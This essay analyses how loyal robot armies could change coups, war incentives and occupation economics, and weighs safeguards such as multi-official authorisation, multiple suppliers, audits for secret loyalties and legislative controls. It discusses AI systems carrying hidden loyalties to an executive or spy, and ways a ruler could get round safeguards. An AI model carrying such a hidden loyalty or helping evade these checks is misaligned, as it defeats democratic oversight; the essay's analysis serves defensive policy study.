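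Weeks's results are a problem for a simple version of selectorate theory, in which a smaller coalition always means more war. They suggest that coalition members' attitudes and power to act also matter. She also objects to the theory's assumption that supporters lose everything when their ruler falls. Senior officials often have a position of their own, based on rank or ability, and can expect the next leader to need them, so it is safer for them to oppose a reckless ruler.

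Robots could weaken these officials without anyone dismissing them. Party leaders can remove a ruler because the army and police will accept their decision. If only the ruler could command the robots, he could ignore their vote. A cautious party dictatorship could then come to resemble a personalist one.

Such a ruler might still avoid war. Weeks argues that personalist systems are belligerent partly because they tend to select leaders whose character makes them more likely to use force. A cautious party leader would not start to enjoy taking risks just because he acquired loyal robots. The danger would be greater if the robots helped someone more ruthless take power, or if the leader became less cautious after years in which no one contradicted him.

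### A strong army or a safe ruler

Dictators also have to fear their own armies. Making an army less able to overthrow its ruler, known as coup-proofing, often makes it worse at fighting. Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* that regimes facing a serious threat of coups waste much of their military power this way, while dictatorships without that threat can fight as effectively as democracies.

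Bharadvaj and Woods, writing on the defence website War on the Rocks, list the four areas of military practice that Talmadge examines: promotion, training, command and information. The table's last column is an inference about machines that reliably obeyed the ruler, because all of Talmadge's cases concern human armies.

| Area | What a ruler who fears a coup does | What loyal machines could change |
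|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Chooses officers for loyalty rather than skill | The ruler could have loyalty and skill together |
| Training | Restricts large exercises, because units that practise together could also rebel together | Machines could practise together without plotting |
| Command | Keeps decisions in the capital, so that officers cannot act alone | Machines could act quickly within limits the ruler had set |
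| Information | Discourages officers from talking to each other and has them watched | Machines could share everything they detected |

Saddam Hussein's Iraq used all four practices. When it invaded Iran in September 1980, its army had modern equipment and surprise on its side, but the invasion stalled within weeks. The army later fought much better, and *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) attributes this to a change in how Saddam saw the threats he faced. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he saw losing the war as more dangerous than trusting his officers, so he expanded the Republican Guard, allowed more realistic training and gave more weight to competence. In April 1988, Iraqi forces recaptured Faw in less than two days.

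If Saddam had had loyal machines from the start, he could have built a better army in 1980 without giving any general the means to overthrow him. Rulers like him now have weaker armies than they could afford, which presumably makes some wars unattractive to them. Loyal machines would remove that restraint.

The weakness of a coup-proofed army was never a very reliable restraint on its ruler, since Saddam Hussein invaded Iran with one. Coup-proofing can also keep a ruler from finding out how weak his army is, because officers who owe their jobs to loyalty have little reason to report bad news. If he received accurate data on his machines' failures, he might decide not to attack. In that case, automation would make him more capable but less likely to start wars he was bound to lose.

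A ruler who did not fully trust the machines might also coup-proof them by dividing them among rival agencies, giving each agency its own software and requiring his personal approval for every large movement. This would make it harder for a hacker or a disloyal engineer to take over the whole force, but also harder for the force to fight as one. Rulers who coup-proof human armies against their generals face the same trade-off.

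### Money without taxpayers

A ruler also needs money, and the people who supply it can ask for something in return. Oil lets some governments avoid this bargain, because a small number of workers and foreign companies can produce most of the state's income. In *Petro-Aggression* (2013), Jeff Colgan studied petrostates, which he defined as countries that earn at least a tenth of their national income from net oil exports.

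Colgan found that oil made governments more aggressive mainly under revolutionary leaders, those who took power by force and set out to transform their societies. Muammar Gaddafi took over Libya in a 1969 coup, fought Egypt and Chad, and sent troops to Uganda to help Idi Amin. Saudi Arabia had far more oil but seldom sent its army abroad in those years. Oil money lets a ruler buy support at home and survive expensive failures, which matters most if he already wants to take risks. Oil can give other rulers a reason to keep the peace, because war would interrupt exports.

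AI could have a similar effect on public finances. As 80,000 Hours points out, governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more productively and pay more tax. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would lose that reason. Elections might continue, but the government could ignore ordinary people's interests without running out of money.

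Colgan's evidence suggests that such income would not by itself make a government warlike. Norway became rich from oil after it had built strong democratic institutions, and its government still has to answer to voters. AI income would probably be more dangerous if it went to someone who had seized power by force, since that person would already have shown a willingness to take large risks. The robot coup therefore matters for foreign policy, although someone who took over a country to get rich might not want to change its society or its neighbours'.

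AI revenue could also be harder to rely on than oil. It would depend on data centres, imported chips and customers, many of them abroad. An enemy could bomb the data centres or stop selling the chips. A ruler who lived on this income would have as much reason as a Saudi king to avoid a war that threatened it.

### What is another country worth?

Even a ruler with a loyal army and plenty of money needs a reason to attack. Territory can be one, if it earns the conqueror more than it costs to hold. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman argued that ruthless occupiers can profit from modern industrial countries. Germany made occupied France pay 20 million marks a day, and by some estimates took more than a third of French output in 1941. French officials, police and workers kept the country running because most thought resistance was hopeless or too dangerous.

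Stephen Brooks argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that conquest is much less profitable in advanced economies built on knowledge and international supply chains. Forcing engineers to have good ideas is harder than forcing miners to dig coal, and many engineers will leave. Foreign investors will also stay away. The machines that make Taiwan's most advanced chips come from the Dutch company ASML, so an invader who captured the factories intact would still need foreign parts and service, as well as the people who know how to run the factories.

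The conqueror's political system also affects the profit from conquest. *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (Fearon 2008) presents a model in which the value of conquered land depends on how the new government would tax it. If citizens of a democracy feel bound to give conquered people equal rights, they cannot exploit them and have little economic reason to conquer another democracy. A dictator who gives his new subjects no rights can keep whatever he takes from them.

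A large garrison can wipe out that profit. In 1995, James Quinlivan, a mathematician at RAND, found that the hardest campaigns to control a population, such as Britain's in Malaya and Northern Ireland, had used about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 residents. At that rate, a country of 40 million would require 800,000 soldiers and police. If each cost $60,000 a year, the total would be $48 billion, or 24 percent of the output of a country that produces $200 billion a year.

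| Occupier and garrison | Income taken from the country | Cost of the garrison | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator with human soldiers | $40 billion | $48 billion | Loss of $8 billion |
| Dictator with robots at a quarter of the cost | $40 billion | $12 billion | Profit of $28 billion |
| Same robots, after the war has halved the country's output | $20 billion | $12 billion | Profit of $8 billion |
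| Democracy with the same robots that spends local taxes locally | $0 | $12 billion | Loss of $12 billion |

In this example, robot garrisons make occupation profitable for a dictator but not for a democracy that grants equal rights. The figures leave out the cost of winning the war, sanctions, and attacks on the robots by residents who might be more willing to destroy a machine than to kill a soldier. The example also depends on robots being able to do the work of an occupation, including searching houses, questioning people and finding informers, which no robot force has yet done.

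Robot labour could change the value of conquest more than robot garrisons would. When French and Belgian troops occupied Germany's Ruhr region in January 1923 to collect coal, German miners and railwaymen refused to cooperate for months. An occupier with robot miners would not need their cooperation. But robots could not replace the skills and foreign connections that Brooks describes unless AI could also do engineers' work.

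If AI could do that, the conqueror could build the same factories at home and would have little reason to seize anyone else's. The main things still worth seizing would be those nobody can build, such as minerals, farmland, water and well-placed ports. Conquest would become more attractive in places that are rich in these things and weakly defended. It would also become more dangerous for the people living there, because an occupier who didn't need their work would have one less reason to keep them alive and healthy.

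### How foreign threats weaken checks at home

A government that fears another country may automate its forces quickly and put off safeguards. Hegseth argued for faster purchases of uncrewed systems by citing the millions he believed America's adversaries were producing. 80,000 Hours warns that rivalry between great powers could push armed forces to deploy AI systems before the systems are safe from misuse.

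It illustrates the political side with an invented story set between 2029 and 2035. Fearing that China will overtake it, the United States puts all its AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. The president later proposes blocking a merger that would give one company 60% of the country's computing power for AI, but drops the idea when the council's economic models forecast that China would pull ahead as a result. A few executives end up controlling the important decisions without a coup.

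The threat of a Soviet nuclear attack concentrated power in the American president. A missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, which left no time for Congress to debate a response. The president can still order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval. If automated armies could win or lose a war in hours, governments would have a similar argument for putting them under one person's control.

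Foreign danger has often forced rulers to share power. Governments that needed mass armies sometimes offered people rights in return for fighting, and Saddam Hussein gave his officers more freedom because he feared Iran. In both cases, the ruler needed people to fight well. If machines could fight without such concessions, a ruler might respond to the same danger by taking more control.

Weaker checks on rulers could make war abroad more likely. A ruler whom nobody can remove has more freedom to start a war. His neighbours know this, and they have less reason to trust his promises because no parliament, court or party could hold him to them. If they respond by automating their own forces and removing their own checks, each country will see more reason to fear the others.

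This cycle would not necessarily run out of control. If each increase in threat led to another half as large, the total would level off at twice the first increase, but if each were larger than the one before, the threat would keep growing until something else stopped it. Nobody has measured how strong the effect is. Governments can also respond to a threat by negotiating, or by forming alliances with countries that insist on some checks.

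### Why a secure ruler might fight less

Some leaders fight because they are afraid of their own people. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders in danger of removal by force, such as a coup or revolt, were more likely to start conflicts, while leaders in danger of losing office by regular means, such as an election, were less likely to. A leader removed by force often faces death, prison or exile, so even a war he will probably lose can be worth the risk.

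Suppose a dictator has an 80% chance of falling to a coup this year if he keeps the peace. If he attacks a neighbour instead, he has a 30% chance of winning, which would make him safe, but losing would end his rule. Attacking raises his chance of survival from 20% to 30%, even though he would probably lose the war.

If loyal machines cut his risk of overthrow to 5%, he no longer needs the war, and if they protect him equally well after a defeat, he doesn't have to fear losing it. His chance of staying in power is then 95% whether he stays at peace, wins or loses, so he can decide according to his ambitions, the value of the prize and the price of the machines. This could lead a frightened dictator to fight fewer wars, but an ambitious one who was previously afraid to lose could fight more.

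Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands is the usual example of a war started to distract the public. The military junta invaded on 2 April 1982, three days after large protests in Buenos Aires. But it had been planning the invasion for months, so those protests cannot be the whole explanation. The junta's president, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost office within days of the Argentine surrender in June. With a robot army at home, he might have had less reason to invade, but he might also have stayed in office after the defeat.

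Security in office can also make it easier for a leader to compromise. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), Alexandre Debs and Goemans argue that leaders are more willing to concede when the outcome of a dispute affects their hold on power less and losing office is less dangerous. A dictator who expects his generals to overthrow him if he withdraws from a failed war has reason to keep fighting. A dictator guarded by loyal machines could withdraw, sign a treaty and stay in office.

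However, machines cannot protect a ruler from every consequence of defeat, because the enemy may overthrow him. Amin's troops invaded Tanzania in 1978, and Tanzanian forces drove him out of Uganda the following year. A ruler with no rivals at home would still have to fear being overthrown by a stronger neighbour.

Nuclear weapons make that danger much greater. A dictator might be indifferent to losing 10,000 robots, or even a city, but a nuclear attack could kill him and destroy everything he ruled. A robot army would not protect him from such an attack, so it gives him little reason to try to conquer any of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, or an ally that one of them would clearly defend. This would change if AI could find and destroy nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent could use them, but a ruler would have to be extremely confident of success to try.

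Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and many have no nuclear ally. Ukraine had neither when Russia invaded, and Russia's nuclear weapons helped to deter other countries from sending troops to defend Ukraine. Nuclear weapons also do less to prevent small attacks, because few opponents would believe a threat to destroy a city over a border post. A ruler with a loyal robot army would therefore be freest to use it against weak countries without protectors, or against stronger countries for small gains.

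## What could keep automated forces answerable to more than a few people?

Safeguards could give lawmakers, operators, auditors or rival commanders a say in what a ruler does with an automated force. Democracies already divide control of their armies in similar ways, but many of their rules were written for armies of people.

The table covers misuse at home. Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, that governments buy it from several independent providers, and that auditors check it for secret loyalties. Shared authorisation and minimum staffing apply older ideas about armies to machines. The last two columns are inferences about how each rule would work.

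| Safeguard | Main danger it addresses | Who could remove it | Cost in fighting strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several officials must authorise large or domestic operations | A head of state who orders a coup or crackdown | Whoever controls the list of officials in the software | Delay, or paralysis if an enemy kills the officials |
| No one person commands enough machines for a coup | An ambitious general or minister | The head of state, by merging commands | Forces are slower to concentrate |
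| Several independent suppliers | Hacking and secret loyalties | The defence ministry, or suppliers that merge | Higher prices, and machines that work together less well |
| Outside audits | Secret loyalties and faulty software | Whoever grants the auditors access | Slower software updates |
| A minimum number of human operators | Illegal orders that few people would obey | The ministry, by giving each operator more machines | More staff, and radio links that an enemy can jam |

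### Three signatures out of five

Suppose a country has 20,000 armed machines. Parliament has approved standing orders that let them fire on foreign forces attacking the border. But sending more than 100 of them into one of the country's own cities requires codes from three of five people: the president, the head of the armed forces, the speaker of parliament, the leader of the opposition and a representative of the regional governments. The machines check the codes themselves. The figures are invented.

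Suppose a foreign army invades one night. The machines on the border fire at once, so the three-code rule doesn't delay them. By morning, enemy paratroopers hold a city airport, and the president wants to send 2,000 machines. If each of the five code holders has a 90% chance of answering within half an hour, and all of them would agree, the chance of getting three codes in time is 99%. If the law required all five codes, the chance would be 59%. If the enemy's first missiles had killed two of the code holders, all three survivors would have to answer, and the chance would be 73%. The law would therefore have to name successors, and the president should not pick them.

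Who holds the codes matters more than how many people hold them. Suppose the president has lost an election and orders the same 2,000 machines to surround parliament. He needs codes from two of the other four people. If each has a 10% chance of joining him, regardless of what the others do, his chance of getting two codes is about 5%. But if the head of the armed forces and the speaker owe him their jobs and do as he asks, he has the codes he needs.

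Because any three people can act, the speaker, the opposition leader and the regional representative could send machines to protect parliament from the president. This avoids the danger that the machines would do nothing in a crisis. But three conspirators could use the same power to stage their own coup, though they would have to come from different institutions.

A president would look for ways around the rule. He could send 100 machines at a time, unless the limit counted every machine in the city. He could stage an attack on the border, or use machines already stationed in the capital for missile defense.

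Similarly, at least two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. That rule restrains the missile crew, but not the president who gives the order. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids federal troops to enforce the law at home unless Congress has allowed it. But Congress has already allowed it, through the Insurrection Act, for rebellions and some other emergencies, and that act largely leaves the president to decide whether one exists.

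### Dividing the commands, the suppliers and the operators

A limit on how many machines one general commands would have to be low, because a small part of the force could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. The limit would also do little against a president who commands every general. Dividing a force can also make it fight badly, as happened when Saddam Hussein divided his army to protect himself. A democracy could reduce this problem by dividing its machines among commanders in peacetime and letting parliament put more of them under one commander during a war.

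Buying from several suppliers can increase the danger of a coup. Suppose each supplier's software has a 10% chance of containing a secret loyalty. With a single supplier, there is a 10% chance that the whole force is compromised. With three unrelated suppliers, each providing a third of the machines, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least a third of the force is compromised rises to 27%. If a third of the machines could take the capital while the others stood by, the country would be worse off than with one supplier. If the loyal machines would fight back, so that a plotter needed two of the three suppliers, the chance of a successful coup would be about 3%.

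The United States already wants several suppliers, but mainly so that no company can leave it without AI. Trump criticised "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) and told agencies to buy the most advanced models from several companies. He also ordered them to ensure that no company could disable a system, or change it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. This removes one way a company's chief executive could take control of an army.

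The same memorandum makes suppliers less independent in another way. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads it as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. After the Anthropic litigation, suppliers know that such limits can be expensive. Three companies that accept the same terms still offer some protection against hackers, but much less against a president, because under those terms none of them may refuse him.

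Auditors would need to see the training data and code as well as the finished model. They would also need security clearances, which the government grants. In wartime, the main drawback would be delay. If an enemy changed its jamming every four weeks and each audit took two, drones that needed new software to fly through the jamming could be useless half the time. An army could reduce this delay by separating the software that checks orders from the software that steers the machine, and requiring auditors' approval only for changes to the order-checking software. This would work only if the steering software could not override the order-checking software.

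Limiting how many machines each operator may direct makes a plot harder to keep secret, because more people have to be recruited. Suppose a president needs 1,000 machines and can guess which operators would help, but each one he approaches has a 5% chance of warning somebody. If each operator directs 200 machines, he has to approach five people, and there is a 77% chance that nobody talks. If the law allows only ten machines per operator, he has to approach 100 people, and the chance falls to 0.6%.

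Operators can work far from the front, so the rule need not put more soldiers in danger. But a country that turned to robots because it could not find recruits would lose much of the saving in personnel. The rule would also fail if the machines could keep fighting without their operators. Machines built to survive jamming probably could, so in a war against a capable enemy this rule would weaken a force more than the other four safeguards would.

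### Controlling wars fought by machines

A law can require legislators to approve a war, but unless it defines war in a way that includes machines, a government can avoid the requirement, as the Obama administration did over Libya. A 2005 German law requires parliament to approve armed deployments abroad, which it defines by the involvement of German soldiers. A remote pilot would presumably count, but if machines fought with hardly any soldiers directing them, a government could argue that it had deployed nobody.

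In 2021, the American senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed the National Security Powers Act, which Congress did not pass. The bill defined hostilities by the use of lethal force, including force used remotely. It would have cut the usual time limit for operations without congressional approval from 60 days to 20, and automatically stopped funding when the time ran out.

Such a law would barely hinder the response to a sudden attack, because the president could respond first and ask for approval afterwards. It could do more harm in a long crisis, if an opponent expected Congress to refuse. The bigger difficulty is enforcement. When ten members of Congress sued over Libya, a judge dismissed the case because they had no standing to bring it. In 2019, Congress voted to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen, but Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress could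 not override him. If funding ended automatically, the president would need a majority in Congress to continue, and opponents would no longer need two-thirds to stop him.

Legislators can also approve bad wars, as Congress did with Iraq in 2002. A vote mainly ensures that more people share the blame, which gives them a reason to ask questions beforehand.

Control of the budget is an older restraint. The American Constitution forbids Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, because its drafters feared a permanent army under a single ruler. Congress still uses money to control the Pentagon. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a temporary funding law barred it from starting most new programmes before 11 December 2026. The administration had asked for $350 billion through a special budget bill, but the House's budget plan allowed only $60 billion.

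Withholding money works much better to stop a government buying machines than to stop it using them. Soldiers expect to be paid every month, so an army without money soon falls apart. A robot in a warehouse needs only storage and some maintenance. Ten thousand American LUCAS drones would cost about $350 million, roughly 0.03% of the defence spending that both houses' draft bills would authorise for 2027. A president who already had them could fight a small war before any cut in funding took effect. Legislators would therefore have to decide, before paying for the machines, how many they were willing to see used, and they might have to control ammunition and spare parts as well.

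Voters could use public reports of strikes and deaths to follow a war in which none of their own soldiers died. In 2016, Obama ordered the government to publish yearly figures on American strikes outside active war zones, including those by the CIA, and on the people they killed. Trump revoked that requirement in 2019. A separate law still required the Pentagon to report civilian deaths in its own operations, because a president cannot repeal a law alone.

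Even a legal duty can lapse in practice if nobody does the work. Federal law requires the Pentagon to run a centre for protecting civilians. But according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), the department's inspector general found in May 2026 that civilian protection staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding for a database on civilian harm had ended, and a senior committee had stopped meeting.

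Public reporting would probably reduce fighting strength less than any other safeguard, because a government can delay publication until the details no longer help the enemy. Machines could make reporting easier, since they can record every shot. Outsiders can also count casualties. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) cites a United Nations report that attributed over 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes.

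### How the Pentagon reviews its own weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Three senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. They check, among other things, that engineers have tested the weapon in realistic conditions, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that it will stop or prompt its operator for instructions if it cannot stay within the limits its commander has set.

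Human-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent. Every reviewer works for the Pentagon. The directive concerns what a weapon can do and how well people can control it, so a weapon could pass every test and still obey a president who sent it against parliament or Congress.

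The 2023 directive still appears to be in force. In his June 2026 memorandum, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, but on 16 September Military Times still cited the 2023 version as the department's policy. A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) speculates that the update may relax the requirement for human judgement in non-lethal or lower-risk systems. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, so lawmakers should learn of any change, but it does not need their approval.

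New Pentagon guidance on choosing targets, which officials approved in April 2026 but did not publish, suggests where the policy is going. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, quotes it as saying that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The guidance also calls for clear ethical rules but does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This does not contradict the guidance, which is about future wars.

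Hegseth has also shown how easily a defence secretary can speed up reviews. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he signed a memo in September that gives lawyers ten days to review a weapon for shooting down drones once they have the information they need. Any official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation, and requesters must notify Hegseth's office if they get no answer within 30 days. Soldiers under drone attack have good reason to want these defensive weapons quickly, but an official who has to justify every refusal has an incentive to approve requests.

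The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's oversight of AI on 14 October 2026. It surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some identify targets, while others process surveillance or help commanders plan. In 2021 the Pentagon adopted six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, testing and monitoring. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, four of the ten officials told the GAO that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously once in use.

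The Pentagon office that promotes the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the others. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's advice to deal with the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

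Ten selected projects cannot show how common the problem is among 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most officials had at least begun to apply the tenets, which the GAO's Alissa Czyz described as guidance in a memo, not binding instructions. The staffing figures are more worrying, because they concern the office that is supposed to help all the projects. Congress could not learn from any of this whether a weapon was loyal to one person, since the tenets were not designed to prevent coups.

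A person's approval of a machine's recommendation is not enough if that person lacks the information, time or ability to challenge it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

### The treaty talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so anyone who uses them must distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm. Governments disagree about whether to add limits specific to these weapons and whether to make those limits binding.

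Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its narrow definition would cover few real weapons.

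The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Government experts have two years to draft an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, as A News reports in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. That is far more than the 100, probably because some governments would accept only voluntary rules.

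Supporters could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for this. The mine ban made mines less acceptable and much less common, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same problems, and inspectors would find it harder to check, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous weapon.

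A treaty under the convention would also do little against a coup or a crackdown. In 2001, members agreed to extend the convention to civil wars, but it excludes riots and other "internal disturbances". If troops or machines fired on a crowd in peacetime, only human rights law would apply. Human Rights Watch argued in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that a new treaty should cover policing as well as war.

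The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. How much such a ban would restrain a ruler at home could depend heavily on whether it covers owning the weapons or only using them in war. If states could not build or keep them, a ruler would have none to use at home, but a ban only on their use in war would leave him free to own them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar gap, since it forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on protesters. Even the strictest of these proposals would not stop a ruler who had remotely piloted drones and a few people willing to operate them.

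### Would a rival without limits win?

Hegseth argued in January 2026 that for military AI the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His argument is convincing where machines fight other machines. If one side's weapons fire within a second and the other side's wait for a person to approve each shot, the side that waits will probably lose. A government in a desperate war would also find it hard to hold back machines until auditors had finished.

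But most of the safeguards do not apply to individual shots. In the example of the five officials, the machines on the border needed no codes. A president's ability to surround parliament quickly does not help a country fight a foreign enemy. Requiring a legislature to approve a war after 20 or 60 days would still let machines respond in seconds. Governments can slow decisions about who may start a war or use force at home without slowing their machines in battle.

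Some checks also make an army stronger. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows soldiers what a system can and cannot do. An audit that finds an AI system's secret loyalty to a company's chief executive could also find one planted by a foreign spy. The GAO argued that responsible practices help the Pentagon adopt AI faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

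The objection remains strong against minimum staffing and against treaties that rivals refuse to sign. A country could loosen these limits if a war began, but a ruler might start a war or exaggerate a threat to loosen them. Letting parliament suspend a limit for a fixed period would be safer than leaving that decision to the president.

### Would a ruler bent on power remove the limits?

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but argues that others, such as technically enforced terms of service and government oversight, are beyond one person's power to remove. It adds that leaders may consider a coup only if they see a clear opportunity. By this reasoning, a breakable safeguard can still work by making the first steps of a coup slow, risky or obvious.

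The American record shows that it matters who can change a rule. Hegseth can rewrite a directive by himself, and in February 2025 he dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Trump cancelled Obama's reporting order with a signature, but he would have needed Congress to repeal a law. Trump's memorandum on AI forbids unlawful surveillance and requires respect for the Constitution, but by its own terms it gives nobody a right to sue the government, so if the president ignored it, only his own subordinates could enforce it.

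Engineers could also make some rules slow to change. For example, the list of people who can authorise an operation could be stored on a chip inside each machine, so that a technician would have to open the machine to replace it. If 50 technicians could each refit ten machines a day, changing 10,000 machines would take 20 days, whereas an update over a radio network might take minutes. Those 20 days would give technicians time to refuse, journalists time to find out and parliament time to act. The drawback is that in wartime the army would need just as long to replace a list that an enemy had stolen.

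Removing a safeguard openly can also help the ruler's opponents. In Singh's account of coups, people resist when they expect others to resist, and a public attack on a well-known rule could persuade many people at once that a coup is coming. A ruler would do better to weaken rules gradually by leaving oversight posts empty, letting a committee stop meeting or granting one urgent exception after another. Each step would have an innocent explanation, and the vacancies at the Pentagon may well have one. Laws could make this harder by setting minimum staff numbers for oversight offices and halting the delivery of new machines while posts are empty.

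None of this would help much in a country where the ruler already controls parliament, the courts and the press. In other countries, Forethought argues, even powerful leaders have reason to support limits while they do not know who would benefit without them. The United States may be in that position. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 while a Republican held the presidency, and neither party can know who will be president when machines can replace most soldiers.
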